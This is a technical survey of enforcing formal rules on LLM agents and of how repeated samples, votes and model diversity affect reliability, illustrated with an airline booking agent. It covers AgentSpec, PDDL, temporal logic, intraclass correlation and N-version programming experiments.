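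Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested handwritten rules in three domains. In the first, they gave an agent that writes and runs Python 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for, so the rules had nothing to flag. Excluding those categories, the rate is 91%, in line with the paper's claim of more than 90%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 of them (17%) as harmless.

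The second domain was a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out between 15% and 79% of the hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, and none in the tenth. With rules, it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule about what the robot may pour liquid onto covered 96 hazardous cases. In the third domain, self-driving software using rules from earlier work obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. The researchers wrote the rules for the code and household domains from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, so the results show that the language can express and enforce such rules, but are weaker evidence about whether a developer would foresee a new hazard.

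Evaluating the predicates added little to the running time. On average, it took 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent, which ran for 25.4 seconds in total, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, which ran for 9.82 seconds. A rule that calls the model again or waits for a person takes much longer to evaluate.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the coding agent and the robot, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.3% of the risky code. For the robot, the paper reports 95.6% as both the share of risky cases caught and the precision (the share of blocked cases that are risky), but reports a recall of 71.0%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the robot figures are hard to interpret. For driving, o1 had no example cases, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

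Some of the model's rules were too narrow. They protected the configuration files named in the examples but not similar ones, or limited speed in bad weather only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. When o1 was given a vague instruction to avoid pouring liquids with unsafe results, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Similarly, an airline rule might protect the Friday flight by banning every cancellation.

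### Preconditions and effects in a planning language

AgentSpec rules don't describe what an action does. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for automated planning, gives each action both a precondition and an effect. In simplified form, a cancellation could look like this:

```
(:action cancel
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (active ?b) (may_cancel ?b) (confirmed ?b))
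  :effect (not (active ?b)))
```

The variable `?b` stands for any booking, so one definition covers all of them. A planning program assumes that everything outside the effect stays the same, so it can compute the next state without touching the real system. If the Tuesday and Friday flights share booking b, making b inactive removes both seats, and the program can detect before the agent acts that the goal would fail. The prediction depends on a correct definition. If the definition's author wrongly believed that `cancel_reservation` removes a single flight, the program would not catch the mistake.

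In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) measured the value of checking preconditions. An engineer wrote the PDDL definitions, and an LLM proposed actions for 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. Before each action, a planner looked for any steps needed to make the action's precondition true, such as opening a cupboard before taking something out. The system carried out those steps, if there were any, and then the action.

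With GPT-4o, this raised the success rate from 61.9% to 97.0%. About 23% of the model's proposed actions were initially invalid, and the planner fixed 70% of those, so the gain comes from repairing actions as well as rejecting them. The smaller GPT-4o mini improved from 35.1% to 81.3%. On 16 harder tasks, where the robot had to work out for itself how to "cook" or "rinse" something, GPT-4o improved from 31% to 75%.

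Byrd and colleagues point out that the definitions don't have to cover the whole environment, because the LLM can handle what the planner can't. This suits an airline, which can define its dozen or so tools precisely but not everything a customer might ask. During automatic repair, a planner may add a missing lookup, but it must not treat the customer's consent as another condition to make true.

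### Order over time in temporal logic

A PDDL precondition reads the current state, so it can express "look up the booking first" only if someone adds a fact such as `looked_up` and keeps it up to date. Linear temporal logic, which appeared earlier as a way to write goals, expresses order directly. G means "at every step from now on", F "at some later step", X "at the next step", and p U q means that p holds until q becomes true, and that q does become true. For one booking, the rule is

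(¬cancel U lookup) ∨ G ¬cancel.

The first half forbids a cancellation until a lookup has happened. On its own, it would also require a lookup, so an agent that only answered a question about baggage would violate it. The second half permits trajectories with no cancellation.

To enforce the formula, software converts it into an automaton with three states: not looked up, looked up, and violated. A lookup moves the automaton from the first state to the second, where cancelling is allowed. A cancellation in the first state would lead to "violated", so the harness refuses the call before sending it. A requirement with F, such as "the customer eventually gets a confirmation email", can't fail while there is still time to send the email, so the harness can give a final verdict only when the task ends.

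This basic form of the logic has no variables like `?b`, so each booking needs its own `lookup` and `cancel` propositions. Otherwise, looking up the Friday booking would permit cancelling the Tuesday one. The number of propositions can grow quickly. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) gives the example of putting four plates into four boxes with at least one in each. A formula that treats every plate and box separately has to allow for all 24 ways to do it.

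### Who writes the constraints

Developers and engineers wrote the AgentSpec and PDDL constraints by hand. This may not take long, since formalizing the policies for *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents' plans, took a few hours per benchmark. But whoever writes the constraints has to know both the policy and the notation.

In a second arrangement, a model translates the rules and an expert reviews the translation. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) had experts in temporal logic write safety rules in English, which GPT-4 translated into formulas for the experts to check. The researchers cite evidence that even experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one. They tested 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules at a time. One set of rules covered only the order of visiting rooms, while the other also covered handling objects. The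 table shows percentages of runs.

| Condition | Rooms: task completed | Rooms: no violation | Objects: task completed | Objects: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the prompt, in English | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Formulas enforced, unreviewed | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Formulas enforced, reviewed | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

Translation errors let some violations through. They also blocked legitimate actions, so agents completed fewer tasks. Review fixed nearly all of both problems. Clearer English was not enough, since only 54% and 62% of runs were free of violations when the experts rewrote the rules in the prompt to match the verified formulas. The 100% figures depend on the reviewers, because the researchers used the formulas to define a violation, so breaking a rule that the experts had misunderstood or forgotten would not have counted.

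LogicGuard leaves the writing to a model. After a robot attempts a task, a second LLM reads the whole trajectory and proposes rules of the form

G(state ⇒ X action),

where the action part either requires or forbids something at the next step. One rule from its Minecraft experiments forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe when the agent already has one. On 100 household tasks, completion rose from 47% to 72%. However, the system wrote new rules after failures for up to two rounds, and the comparison has no baseline that simply retries the failed tasks. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%. Rules learned this way suit wasted effort, which shows up in a trajectory. An airline wouldn't want its agent to learn the fare rules by cancelling the wrong tickets.

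*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts from the written policy instead. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, compiles the policy into a program made up of narrow questions for a small LLM, exact functions that extract or count things, and Python code that combines the answers. For the airline, a function could compute the hours since booking, a small model could answer "Did the customer agree to cancel this booking?", and the code could apply the fare rule. This approach handles policies that require judgements about meaning, which pure logic can't make.

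SCOPE was tested on four tasks that involve judging text, such as deciding whether a support agent was right to hand off a customer who had raised the same problem three times. With GPT-5.4 nano answering the questions, the programs scored 85%, 82%, 87% and 78%. The same model scored 60%, 56%, 59% and 38% when it read the policy and gave a verdict directly. GPT-5.5, a much larger model, scored 94%, 89%, 89% and 82% using this direct method, so compilation doesn't beat a strong judge on accuracy alone.

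Compiled programs do give more repeatable verdicts. Over five runs of the fourth task, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the cases, while compiled programs run on two open-weight models did so on only 5% to 7%. But a program can give the same wrong answer every time. Mazza and Levi note that its correctness depends on how the strong model interpreted the policy, and at these accuracy levels an airline should not let a compiled program approve cancellations by itself.

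These results support having a model draft the constraints and a person review them, especially those on irreversible actions. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods precisely. Only Yang and colleagues compared the same constraints with and without review.

### Testing the constraints

A constraint is a piece of software and can contain bugs, so it needs tests of its own before it controls an agent.

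**A checker should be tested on both allowed and forbidden traces**, because one that refuses everything passes every forbidden trace. A trace is a recorded or invented sequence of actions and database states with a known correct verdict. The airline tasks in τ²-bench are a useful starting point. *PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 24 that require the agent to refuse and 26 that require it to change something. Passing a small set proves little about rare errors. If a checker wrongly refuses a share β of legitimate requests, it passes 26 randomly chosen ones with probability (1 − β)^26. A checker with β = 11% would still pass all 26 about 5% of the time, so a perfect score can't rule out a false rejection rate of about one in ten.

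**Mutation testing** means changing one part of a constraint at a time, rerunning the traces after each change, and checking whether any verdict changes. If none does, either the traces don't test that part or the part is redundant. The table applies this method to the fare rule. Unless a row states otherwise, the ticket is economy, three days old and uninsured, and the flight is operating.

| Trace | Correct verdict | Mutation it exposes |
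|---|---|---|
| Booked 20 hours ago | Allow | Lowering the limit to 12 hours |
| Booked 30 hours ago | Refuse | Raising the limit to 48 hours |
| Airline has cancelled the flight | Allow | Deleting a |
| Business ticket | Allow | Deleting b |
| Customer is ill | Refuse | Deleting i |
| Insured, but plans changed | Refuse | Deleting r |
| Insured, and customer is ill | Allow | Deleting (i ∧ r) |

In each trace, one clause decides the outcome. Without the 30-hour trace, a checker with a 48-hour limit would pass all the others.

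SCOPE automates a related search. After each revision, one LLM looks for cases where a single question no longer matches its clause of the policy, and another looks for clauses that the program as a whole gets wrong. A new case counts only if the strong model reaches the intended verdict without seeing it. Removing this search lowered accuracy by four to six percentage points on three of the four tasks and made no difference on the fourth. *MANTRA* (2026) generates compliance tests from manuals and tool descriptions and formally validates the tests themselves with a solver, which yielded 285 tests in six domains.

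A solver can check whether any trajectory satisfies all the constraints at once, but this check can miss contradictions that make a tool impossible to use. Suppose one rule requires the agent to quote the exact refund before cancelling, and another forbids quoting a refund until the cancellation tool has returned it. An agent that never quotes or cancels satisfies both. The solver finds the conflict only when the developer adds the requirement F cancel, meaning that a cancellation happens at some point. The developer should therefore check, for each tool, whether any permitted trajectory uses it.

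The agent's response to an undetected contradiction also matters. Yang and colleagues gave robots three tasks that conflicted with their safety rules. The robots with rules only in the prompt attempted the tasks and broke the rules, while the one with enforced formulas stopped safely.

**Check that a useful action remains.** Rules that are reasonable separately can leave an agent with nothing to do in some state. The condition to test is

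for every reachable state s, there is an action a in A such that the constraints allow a in s,

where A contains only actions that help the customer. Waiting doesn't count. The five facts in the fare rule, together with whether the booking contains the Friday flight and whether the customer has confirmed, give at most 2⁷ = 128 combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. If the agent may always hand the customer to a human, it will pass this test everywhere, so the developer should also count the states in which that is the *only* action left.

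When LogicGuard's learned rules block every action during operation, it falls back on a minimal handwritten set. It also deletes any rule that the agent has tried to break too many times. Gokhale and colleagues prove a limit on how many rules the system can learn from one trajectory while leaving an action open in every state, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the LLM will choose rules that leave one open. Deleting a rule is reasonable if the rule only prevents wasted effort, but it would be dangerous for the fare rule, because an agent that kept proposing a forbidden cancellation would eventually be allowed to make it.

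Some errors appear only in use. Soteria's developers corrected wrongly encoded policies and added missing ones while auditing their results. An airline can do the same by reviewing a sample of refused calls for false rejections and a sample of completed calls for false acceptances. Each error it finds can become a new trace to rerun whenever the policy, tools or database format changes.

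## What makes samples independent, and how to measure it

When a checker stops the airline agent from cancelling a round trip, the harness needs another sample, but extra samples don't help if they all propose the same cancellation. How often that happens depends on two facts that are easy to confuse. Separate samples for one fixed prompt are independent, as long as they share nothing else. Across a set of tasks, however, whether one sample is correct still predicts whether the next one is, because some tasks are harder than others.

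### Separate draws from one prompt

Suppose the harness sends the same prompt in nine separate requests. The prompt and the settings fix the probability of every possible output, and the software uses fresh random numbers for each request, so no output can affect another. For any two outputs a and b,

P(first is a and second is b | prompt) = P(a | prompt) × P(b | prompt).

This property is called *conditional independence*. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) calls this way of drawing samples parallel sampling and contrasts it with enumeration and iterative sampling. In enumeration, the model lists several answers in one response. In iterative sampling, each new prompt includes the answers so far. Later answers depend on earlier ones in both methods.

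The samples are independent only *given the prompt*, and the prompt may contain mistakes. If the airline's harness looks up the bookings once and gets an out-of-date record, all nine samples will start from that record. They are still conditionally independent but may well all be wrong.

### Correlation across tasks

Suppose we pick a task at random from the airline's requests and draw two samples for it. Let θ be the task's success rate, and let μ be the average of θ over all tasks. Let Y₁ and Y₂ each equal 1 if the corresponding sample is correct and 0 if it isn't.

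1. Each sample is correct with overall probability μ, so each Y has variance μ(1−μ).
2. On a task with success rate θ, both samples are correct with probability θ². Averaged over tasks, that is E[θ²].
3. The covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ is therefore E[θ²] − μ², which is the variance of θ.
4. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single Y gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / (μ(1−μ)).

This is the *intraclass correlation*. It is 0 if every task is equally hard, and 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

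Suppose half of the airline's requests are easy, with θ = 0.95, and half are hard, with θ = 0.45. Then μ = 0.70, the variance of θ is 0.25² = 0.0625, and ρ = 0.0625/0.21, or about 0.30. If the first sample is correct, the request is probably easy, and the second sample is correct 79% of the time. If the first is wrong, the second is correct only 49% of the time. The difference between these percentages equals ρ. The first result helps predict the second because it gives information about how hard the request is, not because either sample influenced the other.

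### The effective number of samples

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compare repeated attempts at a task to a survey that interviews several people in each household. People in one household tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews in one home tell the pollster less than ten interviews in ten homes. The correction that survey statisticians use applies here too. If K of n samples on a randomly chosen task are correct, the success fraction K/n has variance

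Var(K/n) = μ(1−μ) × [1 + (n−1)ρ] / n.

With m fully independent samples, each on its own random task, the variance would be μ(1−μ)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of samples:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which Bay and Yearick call the *correlation ceiling*. With ρ = 0.30, nine samples are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than 3.4.

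This matters most when an airline measures its agent's average success rate. If it runs 100 test requests nine times each, the 900 results estimate that rate only as precisely as about 266 requests run once each. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points, but treating the results as independent would give 1.5. Testing new requests would reduce the error much faster than repeating the same ones.

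Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from published logs of two Llama 3 models attempting each problem in two maths benchmarks up to 10,000 times. Their estimates ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. For estimating a benchmark average, 10,000 attempts at a problem therefore gave about as much information as two independent samples.

The ceiling doesn't limit the chance of finding a correct answer. On one of the airline's hard requests, nine samples include at least one correct answer 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.55⁹), and that is the probability that matters if a checker can recognize a correct answer. The effective number of samples also doesn't show how well a vote will do.

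### Why votes settle on the most common answer

Suppose each request has only two possible answers and the agent takes a majority vote. The table compares a set of tasks where θ is always 0.70 with the half-easy, half-hard set, where θ also averages 0.70.

| Votes | Every task at 0.70 | Easy half (0.95) | Hard half (0.45) | Easy and hard together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 45% | 70% |
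| 3 | 78% | 99% | 43% | 71% |
| 9 | 90% | over 99% | 38% | 69% |
| 99 | over 99% | over 99% | 16% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Nine votes reach 90% accuracy when the tasks are equally hard but 69% on the mixed set, slightly worse than a single sample. Voting finds the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. On a hard request, the model gives the wrong answer 55% of the time. A few votes may favour the right answer by luck, but as the number of votes grows, the split gets closer to 45% and 55%, and the wrong answer wins more reliably.

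The effective number of samples would have led us to expect a better result, because 2.7 independent votes should do better than one. Voting can even have opposite effects on two sets of tasks with the same μ and ρ. In set A, three eighths of the tasks have θ = 0.95 and the rest have θ = 0.55. In set B, three eighths have θ = 0.45 and the rest have θ = 0.85. Both sets have μ = 0.70 and ρ = 0.18, but with enough votes, accuracy rises to 100% on set A and falls to 62.5% on set B. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the error rate of an unlimited majority vote equals the share of cases where the chance of a correct vote is below one half. If there are no such cases, correlation only slows the vote's approach to 100% accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives a similar error floor for an unlimited number of different models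 with equally correlated errors.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how fast a vote settles when there are more than two answers. Let γ be the difference between the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and let A be the number of possible answers. A plurality vote of n samples returns the most common answer with probability at least

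1 − (A − 1) × exp(−nγ²/2).

For the hard requests, γ = 0.10, and the formula guarantees 95% certainty after 600 samples, though an exact calculation shows that about 270 are enough. For the easy requests, γ = 0.90, and eight samples are enough. A vote therefore needs many more samples when two answers are almost equally likely than when the model strongly prefers one.

A correct answer can win a vote without a majority if the wrong votes are split among many different answers. Bay and Yearick found this in a log of 500 maths problems that a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, attempted 256 times each. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%. The vote reached that level after about 64 samples and then barely improved, although at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems. Bay and Yearick call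 the 45% the *modal ceiling*, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value.

The gap between the two figures is smaller for more accurate models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer was among the 16 responses in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the responses still included the correct answer 43% of the time. The airline agent is likely to benefit less from scattered errors than a model solving maths problems. There are only a few plausible ways to handle a cancellation, so the agent's wrong samples will often agree, whereas a wrong sum can come out as thousands of different numbers.

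### Correlations in practice

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports the largest test of these ideas. Teams of up to 30 agents, each team sampled separately from a single model, answered five sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions. Across 13 open-weight models, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. At that mean, a team of any size is equivalent to at most 1.3 independent samples.

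To test conditional independence, they used the teams of 30 to estimate how often each model gave each answer to each question. They then simulated votes for every team size by drawing answers independently from those estimates. The simulated accuracy differed from the real accuracy by an average of 0.48 percentage points over 650 combinations of model, task and team size. The smaller teams came from separate runs, so most of these predictions were tested on data that wasn't used for the estimates. The answers were therefore highly correlated even though the draws for each question were independent, and differences between questions were enough to explain the correlation.

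Increasing the number of voting agents from two to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a single agent scored 34.3%, while at least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4% of the questions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also prove a limit on what voting can change. With two possible answers and unlimited votes, accuracy on a task goes from θ to either 0 or 1, so it changes by the smaller of θ and 1−θ. That is never more than 2θ(1−θ). Averaging over tasks gives

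change in accuracy ≤ 2μ(1−μ)(1−ρ).

When the average success rate is 50% and ρ is 0.78, voting can raise or lower accuracy by at most 11 points. The proof covers only two answers, but the limit held for all 65 model-benchmark pairs.

These correlations are probably higher than they would be for current agents. The models had no more than 20 billion parameters, and the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. Two models reasoned first anyway. Their average ρ was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others, and voting with 30 agents improved them by 7.2 and 2.8 points. When a model reasons first, its samples can reach an answer by different routes, so voting can help more.

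Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation, ρ, for agents that use tools. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of agent tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval and reasoning. They recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if ρ rises too, but this can be misleading. If the airline's agent improved from the half-easy, half-hard mixture to 95% accuracy on every request, it would be far more accurate, but its ρ would fall from 0.30 to 0.

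Independent draws can repeat the same error, though researchers sometimes describe such repetition as a failure of independence. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used LLMs to predict the votes of individual people. Over five runs, Claude gave the same prediction every time for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-served group of voters. The paper concludes that the errors are "systematic rather than independent", but the draws may still have been independent, because a model with a 99.9% chance of giving the same wrong answer will repeat it on nearly every independent draw. Isolating the runs more carefully wouldn't fix such errors. Fixing them requires changing the model's most likely answer, for instance by putting better information in the prompt, or using a different model.

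### What temperature can and cannot change

Raising the temperature spreads the samples over more outputs. When a decision comes down to one token, a higher temperature can't change which token is most likely, because dividing all the scores by the same T leaves their order unchanged. The two tokens in the earlier example have scores of 2 and 1. If the second is the right action, its chance rises with temperature but never reaches 50%, so a large enough vote goes to the wrong action at any temperature.

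Most decisions take many tokens, and different chains of reasoning can end in the same action. Temperature could therefore change which action is most common, so its effect on voting has to be measured. Bay and Yearick predict that spreading out the answers will improve the vote but leave the experiment to later work. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran a small version of it with one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 30 samples per question.

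| Benchmark | Temperature | ρ | At least one sample correct | Vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (maths) | 0.2 | 0.92 | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| GSM-Hard (maths) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| MMLU-Hard (knowledge) | 0.2 | 0.98 | 55.5% | 53.2% |
| MMLU-Hard (knowledge) | 1.0 | 0.87 | 63.7% | 53.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.2 | 0.97 | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 1.0 | 0.80 | 47.5% | 29.3% |

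The higher temperature lowered ρ and produced more correct answers, but the result of the vote hardly changed, because most of the added variety was different wrong answers. The test used one run per temperature and a small model that answered before reasoning. These results suggest that a higher temperature is more useful to an agent with a good checker, which can pick out a rare correct sample, than to one that relies on a vote.

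At a temperature near zero, the draws are still independent in the formal sense, but the second one adds almost nothing.

### How samples influence one another

Conditional independence fails when one sample can affect what another sees.

| What the samples share | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One response containing several answers | Each answer depends on those before it | Send a separate request for each sample |
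| A prompt that includes an earlier attempt | The model tends to copy or edit that attempt | Start every sample from the original prompt |
| Memory or files | One run reads notes that another run left | Give each run a fresh copy, and don't merge the copies |
| A cache of responses, or a fixed random seed | The same output comes back several times | Turn the cache off and use a new seed for each request |
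| A live environment | One run changes the records that another run reads | Use separate copies, or allow only lookups until the agent has chosen an action |

Caching the *prompt* doesn't make samples less independent. It saves the model from processing the same text repeatedly, but the software still chooses each output with new random numbers.

Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, measured what happens when a model writes several answers in one response. He asked two models to answer survey questions as 2,000 different people, either one person per request or ten. He compared the correlations between variables, such as income and trust, with those in real survey data. Moving from one person per request to ten raised the average error in the correlations from 0.183 to 0.278 for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 0.187 to 0.415 for Llama-3.3-70B.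 The shared responses mostly exaggerated relationships that exist in the real data.

A second experiment showed that earlier answers in a response influence later ones. Robinson gave the model finished answers for nine people and had it write only the tenth. In one version, the people with a higher body mass index also sat for longer each day. In the other, he rearranged the same numbers so that they sat for less. Over many repetitions with Qwen, the correlation between body mass index and sitting time in the tenth person's answers was 0.96 in the first version and −0.67 in the second. Robinson studied survey answers rather than an agent's decisions, so the effect may differ in size for agents. But the mechanism applies to any model that uses everything already in its response as input for the next token.

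Answers listed in one response can nevertheless look more varied than separate samples. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from specified distributions. When each model wrote many numbers in one response, the best model passed a statistical test on 40% of the distributions. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models passed on none. A model can balance its numbers when the earlier ones are in its context, while a separate request gives its most likely number again. For a vote, the harness needs to count these most likely answers. If it asks for five different ways to handle the cancellation, it will get five, even if the model would choose the first one 95% of the time. The harness can use such a list as candidates for a checker, but shouldn't count it as five votes.

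Showing a model its earlier attempt has a similar effect. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one on 33% to 68% of retries. Models that started again from the original prompt did so on 2% to 14%, and they solved more problems. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found the same tendency in small agents that use tools. Adding a failed call to the prompt often made that call the model's most likely next action, though it had not been the most likely on any test item beforehand.

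Sharing attempts can still improve the final answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34% to 62% for teams of five. Much of this probably came from the chance to reason before answering again, since having one other agent on the team helped as much as having 29. But the revised answers are no longer independent evidence. In one case, five agents estimated how far a line of all Australians holding hands would reach. One agent's estimate was close to the truth, but after reading the others, it divided its result by ten to match them, even though the prompt included an instruction that consensus was not the goal. A harness that uses revision should save the original answers first and measure agreement on those.

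How the harness sends requests also matters. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested LLMs on an economics exam, used a service that keeps no information between requests and wrote the full prompt anew each time. That service can pass requests to different hosting companies, some of which cut off long outputs. Samples from those hosts would not have come from the same distribution as the rest, so the study excluded hosts with low output limits when one with a higher limit was available. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) made a separate call for every sample in case several completions returned by one call might be correlated, but it did not measure whether they are. Requesting several completions in one call differs from asking for several answers in one response, because each completion is generated from the original prompt without the others in its context.

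### Testing logged repeats

An airline can test for both kinds of dependence with a log of repeated runs. For each sample, the log must record the request, the proposed action, whether the action was correct, and which session, machine or batch produced the sample.

Before comparing outputs, the airline has to decide which differences matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each and found that agents were more consistent in the sequence of tools they called than in the arguments they passed, with average consistency scores of 0.87 and 0.69. Some differences were only in date format or message phrasing. Two samples that each cancel a booking should count as the same action only if the booking is the same, even if their explanations differ.

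**The leakage test** shows whether samples from the same session influence one another.

1. Run each request in several sessions, with several samples in each.
2. For each session, take the difference between its success rate and the overall success rate for that request. Square these differences and add them up over all sessions and requests.
3. Shuffle the outcomes at random among the sessions, keeping each outcome with its own request, and calculate the total again. Do this 1,000 times.
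4. If the real total is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, samples in the same session are probably dependent.

Suppose the agent handles one request in five sessions of four samples, and the numbers of correct samples are 4, 4, 0, 4 and 0. Each session is either entirely correct or entirely wrong. Randomly shuffling the 12 successes and 8 failures among the sessions would produce such a split about once in 12,600 tries, so samples in the same session almost certainly share something, such as a memory file. Because the test shuffles results only within a request, differences in difficulty between requests can't cause a false alarm. The test also works with any other yes-or-no property, such as whether the sample proposes a cancellation, so the airline can run it without knowing the right answers.

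Bay and Yearick made a similar comparison across five sessions of the small Llama model. The correlation within a problem was about 0.0007, as one would expect from properly separated draws.

The test can't detect something that all the sessions share, such as an out-of-date booking record. The sessions may all share a response cache too, but long outputs that match word for word at a normal temperature are a sign of one.

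**The intraclass correlation** comes from comparing the variation between requests with the variation within them. For M requests with n samples each, let p_i be the success rate on request i and p the overall rate. Then

B = n × Σ(p_i − p)² / (M − 1),

W = n × Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / (M(n − 1)),

ρ ≈ (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W).

Suppose the agent handles six requests five times each and succeeds 5, 5, 5, 4, 2 and 0 times. The overall rate is 0.70, B is 0.86 and W is 0.083, so ρ is about 0.65. The five samples per request are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Six requests are too few for a reliable estimate of ρ. To measure the uncertainty, the airline can draw whole requests at random from the log, with replacement, and recalculate ρ many times. Drawing individual samples instead would ignore the correlation within each request.

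Bay and Yearick say that the estimate can be unreliable when the agent always or never succeeds on most requests, and that a negative result should count as zero. Pooling tasks with different average scores also inflates the correlation, according to *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of calculation to compare agent configurations. If an airline mixes simple baggage questions with cancellations, ρ will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. If the airline plans to use extra samples for cancellations, it should report ρ for them separately.

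**The value of voting** can be estimated with Fortuna and Bertalanič's simulation. For each request, it draws nine of the logged answers at random, with replacement, takes the vote, and repeats this a few hundred times. It then does the same with one answer and with three. This needs more logged answers per request than the correlation does, because five give only a rough idea of which answer is most common; Fortuna and Bertalanič had up to 90 per question. The airline should also check each request's results separately. If accuracy falls as the number of votes grows, the agent's most common answer to that request is wrong, and voting over more samples will make it fail more consistently.

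## Whether different models, prompts or languages fail differently

Repeated samples from one model tend to fail on the same requests, so the airline could try changing the model or the wording of the prompt between samples. When the agent writes code, the airline could also change the programming language. N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, relies on the same idea. Researchers tested it in the 1980s with human programmers and again in 2026 with coding agents.

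### The 1986 experiment

The case for N-version programming was arithmetic. If two versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, they fail together on one input in a million. Engineers were already relying on this. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Some engineers argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Others argued that testers could check that two versions agreed instead of working out the correct outputs.

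In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson doubted that separately written programs fail independently, because people who solve a hard problem separately often make the same mistakes. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar points, evaluates 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

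Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

After Knight and Leveson's experiment, engineers could no longer justify calculating a combined system's failure rate by multiplying those of its parts. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their hypothesis concerned one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. That hypothesis is separate from the question of how much voting helps when failures coincide.

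### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. The study used five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models. Each combination tested attempted one program in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 admission tests. Most of the others produced no program or one that crashed immediately.

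The researchers ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed. To test for independence, they used Knight and Leveson's calculation. Let T be the number of inputs and p_i the share of them on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is P₀ and the chance that exactly one fails is P₁, where

P₀ = Π_i (1 − p_i)  and  P₁ = Σ_i p_i Π_{j≠i} (1 − p_j).

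The expected number of inputs on which at least two programs fail is therefore

μ = T(1 − P₀ − P₁).

For the 48 programs, μ is 115. The actual number was 429, which is 29 standard deviations higher.

One bad program makes the excess of joint failures over chance look smaller than in 1986, when the actual number was ten times the expected one. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, so by chance alone it would have failed together with other programs about 85 times. The excess is much larger within each language. Two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, compared with expected numbers of 24, 5 and 3.

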